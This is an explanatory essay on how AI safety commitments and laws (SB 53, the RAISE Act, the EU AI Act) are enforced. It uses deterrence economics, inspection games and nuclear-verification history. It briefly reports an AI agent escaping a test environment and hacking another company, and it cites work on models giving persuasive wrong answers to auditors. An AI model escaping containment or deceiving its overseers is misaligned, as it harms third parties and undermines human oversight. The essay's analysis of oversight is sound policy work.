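# Detection probability and the enforcement of AI safety commitments

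## What have AI developers promised, and what happens if they break a promise?

AI safety commitments are promises that AI developers make about how they will build, test, protect or release their models. Some are voluntary, such as a declaration that a company signs at a summit. Others are now backed by law, and a government can fine a company that breaks them. A company breaches a commitment when it does something that breaks the promise as worded at the time. A company that rewrites the promise before doing what it used to rule out has amended the commitment, not breached it, though this may be just as worrying.

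Whether a promise restrains an AI developer depends partly on how likely others are to find out if the developer breaks it. A fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers can follow only once someone learns of the breach. The detection probability is the chance that someone able to respond learns of the breach within a given time. Some breaches are almost certain to be detected. If a company promises to publish a document and doesn't, anyone with a web browser can see that it is missing. It is harder to detect a breach of a promise about what happens inside a private data centre.

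### Four kinds of commitment

Developers train a model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations over data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step. The total number of operations is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but it is convenient for lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a company whose general-purpose model reaches or will reach that level has two weeks to notify the European Commission. A stricter commitment than reporting would forbid training above the threshold.

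Developers have also promised to pause, meaning to stop training a model or hold back its release if it looks too dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training and without the safeguards that the developer places around it. Seven American companies therefore promised the White House in July 2023 that they would protect unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders.

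The remaining kind of commitment concerns disclosure. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves in order to judge its risks, such as whether it could help a novice make a pathogen or whether it could break into a company's network without human help. California now requires the largest developers to publish summaries of such risk assessments when they release a new model.

Most leading developers put these promises in a safety framework, a published document that lists which evaluation results trigger which safeguards. For example, if a model can give serious help with biological weapons, the framework might require the company to tighten security around the model's weights before selling it.

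### The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments, and eight more companies joined in September 2023. The signatories agreed to protect model weights, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release, and to publish a report on each significant new model's capabilities, limits and safety evaluations. These promises applied only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. The commitments included no enforcer or penalty, and the companies said they meant to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

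Three months later President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted the same threshold.

The Seoul commitments were more substantive and included signatories from outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them. It could also withhold commercially sensitive details and details whose release would increase risk. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance. A signatory that broke its promise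 faced embarrassment and possibly legal trouble under general laws against deceiving the public.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The details below come from the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws.

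A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties fall on companies of that size. They must:

- write, publish and comply with a safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework") that covers risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights;
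- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, with summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models in use inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes;
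- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. Employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks may report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate.

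The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so the penalty for a breach lasting several months is hard to predict. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Theft of model weights, for example, counts as a critical safety incident under its own heading only if it results in death or bodily injury.

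Since 2026, SB 53 has made it illegal for a company to violate its own safety framework, which was previously only a promise. The law had less effect on the frameworks' content. Companies still write their own and can revise them, and several developers have already loosened theirs.

A developer in California could lose more than the $1 million penalty in SB 53, because the law leaves other legal remedies intact. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it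 give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the deception claim succeeds, breaking a safety promise could cost a developer far more than the SB 53 penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can breach it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will require large frontier developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing risk, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

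The amendments brought the law closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they replaced a definition of large developers based on compute with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. New York's attorney general can seek those penalties.

New York has gone further than California in one respect, by creating a standing oversight office. The office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and it can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The duties could therefore grow without a new vote in the legislature. Large developers must register with the office by 1 January, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November,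 according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European law covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, one tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

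Those duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that spells out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, although the Act still binds it. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, a report on each model by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases. They also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident, with a five-day limit for the theft of model weights. The regulator receives the full documents, but the public may see no more than a summary.

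The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) on the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than under any of the American statutes.

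The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not delay enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models. Staffing may be the more serious constraint on enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

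### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law in the United States. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only Congress or the courts could pose a lasting threat to the state laws.

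A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a proposal that would override state laws but place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard could follow. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is on course to take effect on 1 January.

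### Checks before and penalties after

The three AI laws are mostly enforced after the fact, like a speed limit, rather than through advance approval, which a new medicine needs before it can be sold. California requires a transparency report to be online by the day a model is released, but no official has to read or approve it first. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, but a provider doesn't need its permission to launch. Because enforcement can begin only after a breach, it depends heavily on someone noticing the breach.

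The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied at an earlier stage. It would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol and a means of full shutdown before it began training a covered model. This was not a licence, because no official had to sign off before training started. The blocking power in the Senate draft would be closer to a licence.

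The state has since moved partway back in this direction. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Recommendations he released on 18 November would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same package would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported. The package is a proposal, and legislators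 could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

Requiring developers to pass a check first would reduce the problem of detection without eliminating it. The regulator would no longer have to discover a bad safety report months later, but it would still have to detect a company that trained a model in secret and never submitted it.

### Three questions to ask of any commitment

Some breaches become visible sooner than others. A missing transparency report is visible on the day a model is released. But if a company skips a promised safeguard on a model it uses only internally, there may be no outward sign for months, and SB 53 requires no transparency report until the company deploys the model to others.

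In California, developers send quarterly summaries of internal risk confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public-records requests. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties. The office may pass on incident reports, but a breach is effectively hidden if the only people who know about it cannot or will not act on it. Outside critics have publicly accused developers of breaking safety commitments, but they cannot sue for the penalty or make a company open its files.

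The response window is the time between the start of a breach and the point at which a response can no longer reverse the advantage gained or the harm caused. The window is long when a company fails to publish a promised report, because it can publish late and readers lose only some time. It is shorter when a company trains through a promised pause, because the company may pull ahead of its rivals before anyone objects. If model weights are stolen, the window can close within hours, because fining the developer does not retrieve the stolen copy.

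## How does the chance of being caught determine whether a rule deters?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). He argued that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In his account, offenders need no special motives. They differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and they will behave differently if that changes.

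For a company that cares only about its average profit, the argument fits on one line. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the detection probability, F the fine, and L everything else the company loses if someone catches it, such as customers, contracts, key staff or a private lawsuit. The company keeps its commitment when

G ≤ p(F + L)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Subtracting G from it gives the deterrent value, which is negative when a breach is profitable. The formula assumes the company keeps its gain even after detection. If a court can confiscate the profits from a breach, as California's Attorney General wants in the OpenAI case, L should include those profits too.

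### A worked case

Suppose a developer has promised to spend two months evaluating a new model before releasing it, and skipping the evaluations would bring in an extra $10 million. The table shows the detection probability at which breaking the promise stops being profitable, for a gain of $10 million and for one of $100 million. The example is invented, but $1 million is California's maximum fine and 3 percent of revenue is the EU's.

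| What the developer loses if caught | Total loss | p needed if G = $10 million | p needed if G = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fine | $1 million | No p is enough | No p is enough |
| A $1 million fine and $200 million in other losses | $201 million | About 5% | About 50% |
| A fine of 3% of $20 billion revenue | $600 million | About 1.7% | About 17% |

With only the $1 million fine at stake, the developer comes out $9 million ahead even if detection is certain, so more inspection would not deter it. If it also stands to lose $200 million in business, a 5 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it, and the fine adds little.

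Raising p can therefore deter a breach only if the total loss from being caught exceeds the gain. If it doesn't, a government that wants more compliance has to raise the penalty first. Once the loss is larger than the gain, a small change in p can reverse the decision. A developer facing the $600 million fine would breach for a gain of $10 million if it put p at 1 percent, but would comply if it put p at 2 percent.

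The gain is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A two-month head start on a minor product might be worth little, but a developer that expects the first release to capture a market could value the same head start at far more than $100 million.

Detection doesn't guarantee a penalty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes the certainty of punishment as a product of several probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors bring charges, that a court convicts and that a sanction follows. Suppose regulators impose the $600 million fine in only one of every four cases they detect. The fine then counts as $150 million in the formula, and the detection probability needed to protect a $10 million commitment rises from 1.7 to 6.7 percent. Some other losses can come before a court rules, such as customers leaving on the day the news breaks.

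In the formula, halving p, the chance of being caught, cancels out doubling the loss, but real companies may not treat the two as equivalent. A 50 percent chance of losing $20 million and a 5 percent chance of losing $200 million both cost $10 million on average. A cautious company will fear the $200 million loss more, because it might not survive it, while a company that likes risk will prefer the 5 percent chance. Becker showed that raising p deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage only if offenders like risk. If they are cautious, raising the penalty deters more.

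### Why the fine should exceed the harm

Some breaches save the offender more than they cost other people, and many economists would allow them if the offender paid for the damage. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive the fine that would achieve this. If an offence does harm h and the state catches offenders with probability p, the fine should be h/p, so that offenders pay h on average. For a breach that does $50 million of harm, the fine should be $500 million if the regulator catches one such breach in ten, and $2.5 billion if it catches one in fifty. The formula fails when h/p exceeds the offender's total assets.

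A government can also choose how much to spend on detection. Inspectors need salaries, while raising the fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to set the fine as high as they can pay and catch very few of them. Polinsky and Shavell add that the state should still tolerate some offences, because the last few it could prevent do only slightly more harm than good, and preventing them costs money.

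Few scholars take the extreme version literally. Even a small risk of ruin harms cautious people, and that harm counts against it. When the penalty is severe, juries may also be reluctant to convict, and offenders may try harder to hide what they did. In both cases, raising the penalty F makes the offender less likely to face it.

In practice, detection is often as rare as the theory recommends, but corporate fines are much smaller than it recommends. Polinsky and Shavell cite US figures showing arrests for 13.8 percent of burglaries and audits of 1.7 percent of individual tax returns in 1995. They also cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on companies averaged 33 percent of the harm done. Under the h/p rule, a fine of a third of the harm is too low even if detection is certain. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine should be thirty times larger. The estimate leaves out restitution,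 civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the true shortfall is smaller.

The state can also fine a dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If detection is certain, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a rupture, and more companies can afford to pay it. But a substandard tank is harder to detect than a rupture because someone has to inspect it. Many AI safety commitments resemble the rule against substandard tanks, since a developer that skips a promised evaluation has broken its commitment whether or not the model ever hurts anyone.

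### Delay and belief

A fine that arrives years later deters less, because the company can use the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $600 million fine paid after five years is worth about $373 million today. For the expected fine to outweigh a $10 million gain, the probability of detection must then be 2.7 percent instead of 1.7 percent. A developer convinced that the next two years will decide the market might discount the future at 50 percent a year. The same fine would then be worth about $79 million, and the required probability would be nearly 13 percent.

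There is much less evidence on the delay before punishment than on the other parts of the model. Nagin says delay is difficult to measure, and that even in theory its effect is unclear for penalties other than fines, since some people would rather get a punishment over with. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood and ahead of its severity as an influence on whether people obey rules.

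The developer can act only on its own estimate of p. If a regulator secretly doubles its inspections, the extra inspections deter no one until companies find out about them. According to Nagin, surveys show that people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend. But a change in belief doesn't always change behavior. One study he cites followed young American men as they reached the age at which adult courts would try them. Their average estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, and the researcher found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

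Outsiders can also misjudge the chance of being caught. Arrests per reported crime cover only the crimes that people thought worth attempting, and Nagin points out that the figures leave out the opportunities people passed up as too risky. A regulator's record of cases would have the same gap, so it could show a low success rate against the breaches that happened even if the threat of detection had prevented many others.

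### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. His evidence on severity includes several studies of sudden increases in penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began moving gun cases against people with criminal records to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Researchers compared the city's gun homicide rate with those of similar cities, and adult arrests with juvenile arrests, and found no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall measurably at age 18, when penalties rise sharply.

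California's "three strikes" law did deter some crime. Under it, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Researchers compared them with people who had also been tried twice for serious crimes but were convicted of a lesser crime the second time. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group facing the long sentence, though the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

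Evidence on how the chance of being caught affects crime comes mostly from changes in policing. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent there. In Washington, D.C., police increased their presence around the National Mall by perhaps 50 percent during terrorism alerts, for reasons unrelated to local crime, and crime there fell significantly. After German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud increased less.

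The Danish case is a reason not to apply this research too directly to AI developers, whose breaches look more like fraud than robbery. Most of the deterrence in Nagin's review seems to come from officers whose visible presence prevents crimes. He found little sign that faster responses or better investigations raise the risk of arrest. A regulator that examines a safety report months after a model's release is investigating after the fact, as a detective does, and the evidence that this deters is weak.

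Penalties can still matter. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", which is easy to misread as saying that penalties have no effect. The studies of severity mostly concern prison sentences that were already long, and Nagin interprets them as showing diminishing returns. He also describes a randomised trial in which courts threatened people who hadn't paid their fines with imminent jail. Even a short stay was a powerful incentive to pay, and detection worked because it led to an unpleasant consequence. A $1 million fine is light for a company with billions in revenue, so a heavier penalty could still make a large difference.

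### The evidence on companies

Companies may respond differently from burglars, and the research on them is thinner. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed studies of laws, inspections and punishments aimed at companies and their managers. They found 265 eligible studies but could calculate an average effect in only 19 of 40 categories. Most of the averages suggested deterrence but were not statistically significant, and a few suggested the opposite. Less rigorous studies were more likely to show an effect, so some of the apparent deterrence may not be real.

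Simpson and colleagues found no significant effect at the company level from laws (five studies), regulatory policy (18 studies) or punitive sanctions (ten studies). *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, published on the US Justice Department's ratings site, CrimeSolutions, rates the strategies "Ineffective" based on these results.

Two years later, four of the researchers published a more hopeful analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had a consistent effect. In a published comment, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (2016) wrote that inspections seemed particularly important in driving "detection-driven deterrence".

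Becker's model would predict this, but fear of detection may not be the whole explanation. Inspectors also tell companies what they are doing wrong, and some companies then fix it. Nobody has a reliable count of undetected corporate crime, so if more inspections uncover more offences, deterrence will look weaker than it is. The evidence that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment is fairly strong for street crime but only suggestive for companies.

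### The Harrington paradox

The economist Winston Harrington observed in 1988 that most American polluters seemed to comply with the law most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected most of them and seldom fined the violators they found. This became known as the Harrington paradox, because polluters would break the law constantly if fines and inspections were all that mattered.

The chance of being caught hiding a salary from the US tax authority is far higher than the audit rate, because employers report wages. Polinsky and Shavell multiply the 1.7 percent audit rate by the tax owed plus a 20 percent penalty, and find that an American who underpays by a dollar can expect to pay back about two cents. If audits were the only way to get caught, their calculation would imply that nearly everyone who could underpay would do so.

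Harrington's own explanation was that regulators can treat companies differently depending on their record. Suppose a regulator inspects trusted companies once every twenty years on average. It doesn't fine them for a first breach, but it puts them on a watch list for ten years, where extra inspections and paperwork cost them $30 million a year. A breach then carries a 5 percent chance of losing $300 million, an expected penalty of $15 million, which is enough to deter a breach worth $10 million without any fine. In Becker's terms, the cost of closer scrutiny is part of L.

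Some other explanations also involve terms in the formula. Companies may overestimate p, or fear for their reputations, which Simpson and colleagues describe as a potentially powerful deterrent for public companies. Many rules cost little to follow, so G is small. Some managers obey the law because they think they should, a motive the formula leaves out. Compliance may also be lower than it appears, especially where the figures come from companies' own reports, with weak detection both encouraging breaches and hiding them.

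The paradox means that AI developers may keep their promises even when fines are small. The watch list works because a company expects to deal with the same regulator for years and gains only a little from each breach. It is less likely to deter the most tempting breaches, because a developer that thinks one breach could put it permanently ahead of its rivals has much less reason to worry about extra inspections later.

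### When inspectors respond to incentives too

So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors decide how often to look, and they may look less if they expect to find nothing. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Suppose a company gains 10 from a breach but loses 40 if an inspector checks, and a check always uncovers a breach. Each check costs the inspector 1, and catching a breach is worth 5 to the inspector. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

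No fixed pair of choices can last. If the inspector never checks, the company will breach. If the company always breaches, checking is worthwhile, so the inspector will check every time. The company will then comply, the checks will turn up nothing, and the inspector will stop. The only equilibrium is for both to act unpredictably:

- The company is indifferent between complying and breaching when its gain equals its expected loss, 10 = 40 × the inspection rate. The inspector therefore checks 25 percent of the time.
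- The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a check equals its expected reward, 1 = 5 × the breach rate. The company therefore breaches 20 percent of the time.

If the penalty doubles to 80, the inspection rate falls to 12.5 percent, because a smaller risk of being caught is enough to make the company indifferent between complying and breaching. The breach rate stays at 20 percent, since it depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. This result is known as the paradox of penalties. Official statistics would be misleading, because the inspector would catch a breach in 2.5 percent of periods instead of 5 percent, and the heavier penalty would appear to have halved the breach rate.

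To reduce breaches in this game, a government has to change the inspector's incentives. Halving the cost of a check, or doubling the reward for a catch, would cut the breach rate to 10 percent. But if each check of an innocent company cost the inspector an extra 3 in the example above, the breach rate would rise from 20 to 50 percent. Regulators face a similar cost when they fear embarrassment or a lawsuit for investigating and finding nothing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of the same form between an AI model that may give persuasive wrong answers and another model that audits it, and includes a cost to the auditor for flagging a good answer.

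The exact percentages deserve some scepticism, because Agarwal and colleagues show that players who adjust gradually don't generally settle at the equilibrium. Real companies and regulators might instead go through phases of laxity and crackdown.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The paradox of penalties disappears if the inspector can choose a rate in advance and stick to it. Becker makes this assumption, as do Polinsky and Shavell. If the inspector announces a rate of 26 percent, the company gains 10 from a breach but loses 10.4 on average, so it always complies. Breaches fall from 20 percent to zero with barely any more inspection. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because doubling the loss to 80 lets the inspector achieve the same result at a rate of 13 percent, with half as much inspection.

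The promise to inspect is hard to keep once every company complies, because the inspector is then paying for checks that never catch anyone and would save money by quietly skipping them. Companies that suspect this will start to breach again. The inspector therefore needs some constraint, such as a legal minimum number of inspections or a random draw that outsiders can verify. It also helps to judge inspectors by whether companies comply, because an inspector rewarded only for catches does worse under full compliance than in the original game.

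Commitment also lets a regulator deter more companies on a small budget. Imagine 100 companies in the position of the one above and a regulator that can afford six checks a year. If it spreads the checks evenly, each company faces a 6 percent risk of being checked and all of them breach. If it publicly names 20 companies and directs all six checks at them, those 20 face a 30 percent risk and comply. Polinsky and Shavell mention a tax version of this idea, in which the authority audits only people whose surnames begin with certain letters. There are few large AI developers, so a regulator might be able to cover them all.

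These examples assume that a check always gives the right answer, but tests of AI models can be wrong. A dangerous model may pass on a limited set of questions, and a safe one may fail. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can still make breaking a rule unprofitable without driving out companies that follow it. In their scheme, a developer pays to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. Suppose entry costs 10 and the licence is worth 50 if the model passes and nothing if it fails. If a non-compliant model passes 15 percent of the time, its licence is worth 7.5 on average, which is less than the entry fee, so its developer stays out. If a compliant model passes 90 percent of the time, its licence is worth 45 on average, so its developer enters.

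Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only if no mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant (and if the non-compliant set includes its boundary). Many reasonable rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule caps a model's error rate at 10 percent for every group of users. One model errs 14 percent of the time for men and 4 percent for women, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a company that picks between them at random for each query has a 9 percent error rate for everyone and passes without improving either model. Long checklists are prone to the same problem, even when a regulator could enforce each item separately.

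Their analysis covers only rules about behaviour that a regulator can test from outside. They treat rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable through such tests. Tests of a model's answers also can't show whether a developer has kept a promise to guard model weights or stop a training run.

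## What does arms control show about detecting violations?

Governments have spent decades trying to learn what their rivals do inside closed buildings, and promises to stop a training run or guard model weights are hard to verify for the same reason. Some of the longest-running inspections cover civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, inspects nuclear plants to check that governments aren't taking material to make bombs. Unusually for an inspectorate, it has published numerical targets for detection probability.

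### How the IAEA put numbers on detection

The agency starts with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

Inspectors also have a deadline. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared country would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three weeks if it started with a pure compound such as plutonium oxide, and one to three months if the plutonium was still inside spent reactor fuel. Its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* set matching "timeliness" goals. Inspectors were supposed to detect a theft of separated plutonium within one month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, within one year.

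The glossary also gave target detection probabilities of 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low"), which inspectors used to decide how many items to measure. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium metal. A government that wants 8 kilograms could empty four cans and refill them with something of the same weight. If inspectors pick cans at random and measuring a fake always exposes it, they need to measure 44 cans for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four fakes, but only six for a 20 percent chance. The government might instead skim 80 grams from every can, and inspectors would then need more precise measurements to detect the loss.

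Inspectors who measured six cans every month would have a 22 percent chance of finding a fake on their first visit and about a 95 percent chance over twelve visits. Most of that chance would come from visits after the one-month deadline, when the government might already have a bomb. Even checking every can each month might not catch the theft in time, because a government that took the metal the day after an inspection could finish the components before the next one. It would still have to assemble the weapon, a step the agency's time estimates don't include.

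False alarms are a further constraint. The agency usually capped the chance of one at 5 percent for each statistical test. If inspectors tested 100 facilities and one had lost material, they could expect about five false alarms and would have a 90 percent chance of a real one. Most alarms would have an innocent explanation, so an alarm could only be the start of an investigation.

The agency still uses the 8-kilogram figure, but it now plans inspections country by country. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, agency staff work out how a country could plausibly obtain a significant quantity, including through secret facilities. They then set performance targets, such as a required probability of detection within a given period, taking into account the country's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors. These plans are internal documents, so outsiders can't look up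 the target for a given country. The glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it says better detection should deter more.

The 90 percent target applied to material that governments had declared. Inspectors can't use a sampling formula to calculate the chance of finding a plant they don't know exists.

### Four cases from 1963 to 2019

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides disagreed about how much a cheater could hide, because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. If instruments had picked up 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three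 visits would have given a 6 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven visits 14 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme anyway, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western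 scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on a process of mutual visits. That process lapsed before foreigners had seen inside Russia's main military laboratories.

Iraq, by contrast, did have inspectors. They visited its declared nuclear sites through the 1980s and reported no diversion, while Iraq was enriching uranium for a bomb using equipment it hadn't declared. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Even then, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family dispute, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).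 The IAEA responded with reforms that led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors wider access, so they could check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct.

In 2002, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. They concluded that Iraq was still pursuing its weapons programmes, which it had suspended by 1996. Coe and Vaynman report that this judgement was almost entirely presumption, because Iraq had concealed its activities so well before that the lack of direct evidence seemed unsurprising. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

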